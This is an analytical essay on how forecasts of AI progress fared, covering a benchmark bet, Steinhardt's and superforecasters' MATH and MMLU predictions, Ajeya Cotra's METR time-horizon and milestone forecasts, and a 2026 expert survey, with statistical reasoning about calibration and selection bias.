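The bets were settled long before either deadline, so nobody had to rule on each condition. Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if two conditions were met, and by 2026 AI systems had passed 90% on MATH and won Olympiad gold. The dishwashing and driving conditions were still unmet. The MMLU condition is less clear, because a system can average over 90% and still score below 80% in one subject. Early in 2025, traders on Manifold gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning the 2026 version under its original terms.

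Combining the conditions made the bet harder to win than it looked. Suppose each of the seven had only a 25% chance of being met by the deadline. If they were independent, the chance that no more than one would be met is

0.75⁷ + 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶ = 0.44

The pair would then have been more likely to lose than to win, even though each condition was unlikely. If the conditions had all depended on the same advances, so that either all or none would happen, their chance of winning would have been 75%. The bet was therefore partly about how closely the conditions were linked.

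Barnett's most useful lesson was that a low starting score can mostly reflect how little anyone has tried. The old MATH record of 6.9%, for example, came from a version of GPT-2, which was already outdated. He first looked at the problems after Minerva's result, decided the test was easier than its reputation suggested, and shortened his AGI timeline by only a few years in response. By the end of the bet, his median date for AI to radically transform human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

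The shortage of takers was also weak evidence about what people believed. One reader noted that the original claim gave dangerous AI a probability of just over 30%, while accepting the 2026 bet at even odds made sense only at a probability above 50%. Others objected that money would be worth little to someone who expected a catastrophe before the payout. But the bet's conditions were much easier to meet than AGI, so someone who thought AGI was close should have found the odds attractive. One commenter wondered whether people believed what they said about timelines.

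### Earlier forecasts on the same tests

Professional forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. In 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on several benchmarks for each of the next four years. The forecast for MATH in mid-2022 was 12.7%, but the record reached 50.3%.

Some forecasters did better in the next round. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared his own forecasts and those of several groups with the records at the end of June 2023, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both scores were well within the range he had expected, and Metaculus did slightly better than he did. In mid-2022, the median forecast for MMLU on the forecasting site Hypermind was only 72.5%, and the actual score was far outside the range its forecasters thought likely.

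In a separate tournament, superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) initially gave the record MATH score only a 5% chance of exceeding 55% by 2024. It passed 55% a year early. They had made that forecast without taking Minerva into account, and they raised it later in the tournament. AI experts did better, though Steinhardt thought they were probably overconfident too.

Steinhardt suggests that effort explains part of the experts' improvement. He had previously judged them by hallway conversations, whereas in the tournament they gave formal numbers and could win small amounts of money. But he had only two results to judge his own forecasts by, and one new method had produced most of the surprise on MATH. Neither round shows that one type of forecaster is reliably better.

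### Cotra's 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts had been too high for almost every benchmark and much too low for revenue. In the same post, she gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. She guessed in a later post (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that AI agents would reach a time horizon of over 100 hours on software tasks like METR's by December, if it could be measured.

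Her reason was METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Her January forecast implied a doubling about every 5.7 months from Opus 4.5's release, which would put a record-setting model in early February at 6.4 hours. METR's estimate was 0.9 doublings higher. The lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours, which implies a standard error of about 0.6 doublings on the low side. The estimate was therefore about 1.5 standard errors above the forecast, or 1.2 after allowing for the error in the estimate for Opus 4.5. On that evidence alone, her January trend could still have been right.

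Going from 24 hours to 100 takes two more doublings. The next table shows what different assumptions about Opus 4.6 and the pace of progress imply for the end of 2026. The 8-hour row uses the lower estimate METR got when it gave every model's curve the same slope.

| Opus 4.6's horizon | Doubling every 5.7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 30 hours | 52 hours | 104 hours |
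| 12 hours | 45 hours | 78 hours | 156 hours |

Accepting the 12-hour estimate in full would justify raising Cotra's forecast to about 45 hours. Getting past 100 hours also requires a doubling time of about three and a half months or less. METR's estimate of an 89-day doubling time for models since 2024, published two weeks after her January forecast, was some evidence for that. The 12-hour estimate was a good reason to raise her median, but most of the increase depended on a judgement about the doubling time.

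Cotra said she didn't take METR's 12-hour estimate of the model's time horizon literally. She gave more weight to the model's successes on 14 of the 19 tasks over eight hours, four of which it had solved reliably. If it solved those four every time, the other ten half the time and the remaining five never, its average success rate would be 47%. METR's curve for a model with a 12-hour horizon predicts about the same rate for a 16-hour task. The task results therefore support the estimate, but they aren't independent evidence for it because METR used them to calculate it.

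She also had evidence from outside METR's tests. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She acknowledged that these tasks were unusually well specified, but they made it harder to believe that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later.

Later measurements have been closer to her January forecast than she expected. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the organisation's task suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR could give only a minimum of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Press reports on METR's November update put the latest models at about a work week, or 40 hours. That is 1.3 doublings below her March guess and 0.7 doublings above her January median. Her January forecast had given a one in five chance of exceeding roughly 40 hours.

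The comparison is rough because the 40-hour figure is second-hand and comes from METR's newer, more open-ended suite. Cotra's March guess was about tasks like those in the older suite, so it could be more accurate than it looks. But anyone who bet in March on 100 hours would probably need another large jump before the end of December.

### Ten forecasts scored in August

In January, Cotra also chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones to which she gave about 20%. In August, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged how they stood:

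| Area | 80% task | Status on 13 August | 20% task | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not met |
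| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Met | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The clearest result was in mathematics, where several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad. AI agents had also solved more than a dozen open research questions, but readers told Cotra the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write a publishable paper. She decided AI had met that forecast "in spirit".

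Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the count alone doesn't show this. Her probabilities implied that AI would meet five of the ten milestones by the end of the year. If each milestone's weekly chance of being met stayed constant until it happened, she should have expected 3.7 by 13 August. She counted three as met or probably met, or four with the mathematics paper. Her claim has more support if she expected most milestones to come late in the year, as she might if AI abilities build up steadily.

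The scoring also took a lot of judgement. Cotra relied on help from two AI models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, which disagreed about the children's party. Fable initially counted the four-minute video as done, but when she asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. She noted that she had picked easily specified tasks, which tend to be easier for AI. A forecast about messier work might have come out differently.

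### A panel overtaken within weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Their median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR gave Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's median and 0.13 doublings below the experts'. At a doubling time of four months, the longest horizon would reach the experts' median in about 16 days.

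The experts forecast growth from the survey's baseline of 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December. That is one doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. They were wrong mainly because a single release was about to double the baseline. Applying the same trend to the new record would have given a forecast of about 6.7 hours.

The longer forecasts are harder to defend. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. If it reached eight hours at the start of 2030, it would have doubled every 29 months after 2026, about a quarter as fast as the trend implied by the experts' 2026 forecast. These medians come from separate questions, so few individuals may have held both views, but experts as a group seem to have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which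 implies a milder slowdown.

A new record could increase the panel's error, but the final figure can't fall below 3 hours 6 minutes unless METR issues a correction.

### What the record supports

The 2025 survey gives clear evidence that AI progress had not stalled. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 40 points if based on the organisers' starting scores, or by 28 if based on the higher scores available after o3 and o1.

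The survey is much weaker evidence of how fast progress is beyond that. Five benchmark results with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.7 independent results, or 2.3 if the correlation is 0.3. But scores were above the forecast on Cybench and below it on SWE-bench Verified, so one strong model hadn't lifted every result by the same amount.

It is also too soon to call the forecasters well calibrated. They could add ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the result, and about 81% of these ranges did so on the five benchmarks, compared with only 58% for revenue. But the 81% combines hundreds of ranges for the same five outcomes, and each person had at most five chances. If the results are independent, someone whose ranges contain the result 80% of the time has a 74% chance of getting at least four of five right, compared with 19% for someone whose ranges contain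 it half the time. The better forecaster is therefore about four times as likely to get at least four right, and the advantage is smaller if the results move together.

The other cases can make underestimates seem more common than they are, because people tend to write about forecasts whose results surprised them. Early reviews add to this bias. A record high can't go down, so a forecast of one can prove too low at any time but too high only at the deadline. Cotra reviewed her time-horizon forecast ten months before its deadline, and METR's new measurement exceeded some of the forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel before the survey closed.

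Forecasting rounds that ran to their deadlines are fairer tests, and their results are more mixed. Forecasts for MATH in 2022 were far too low. In 2023, some groups' forecasts were about right and others were too low. In 2025, the median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The organisers of the 2026 survey will score it after the year ends, so any overestimates will count too.
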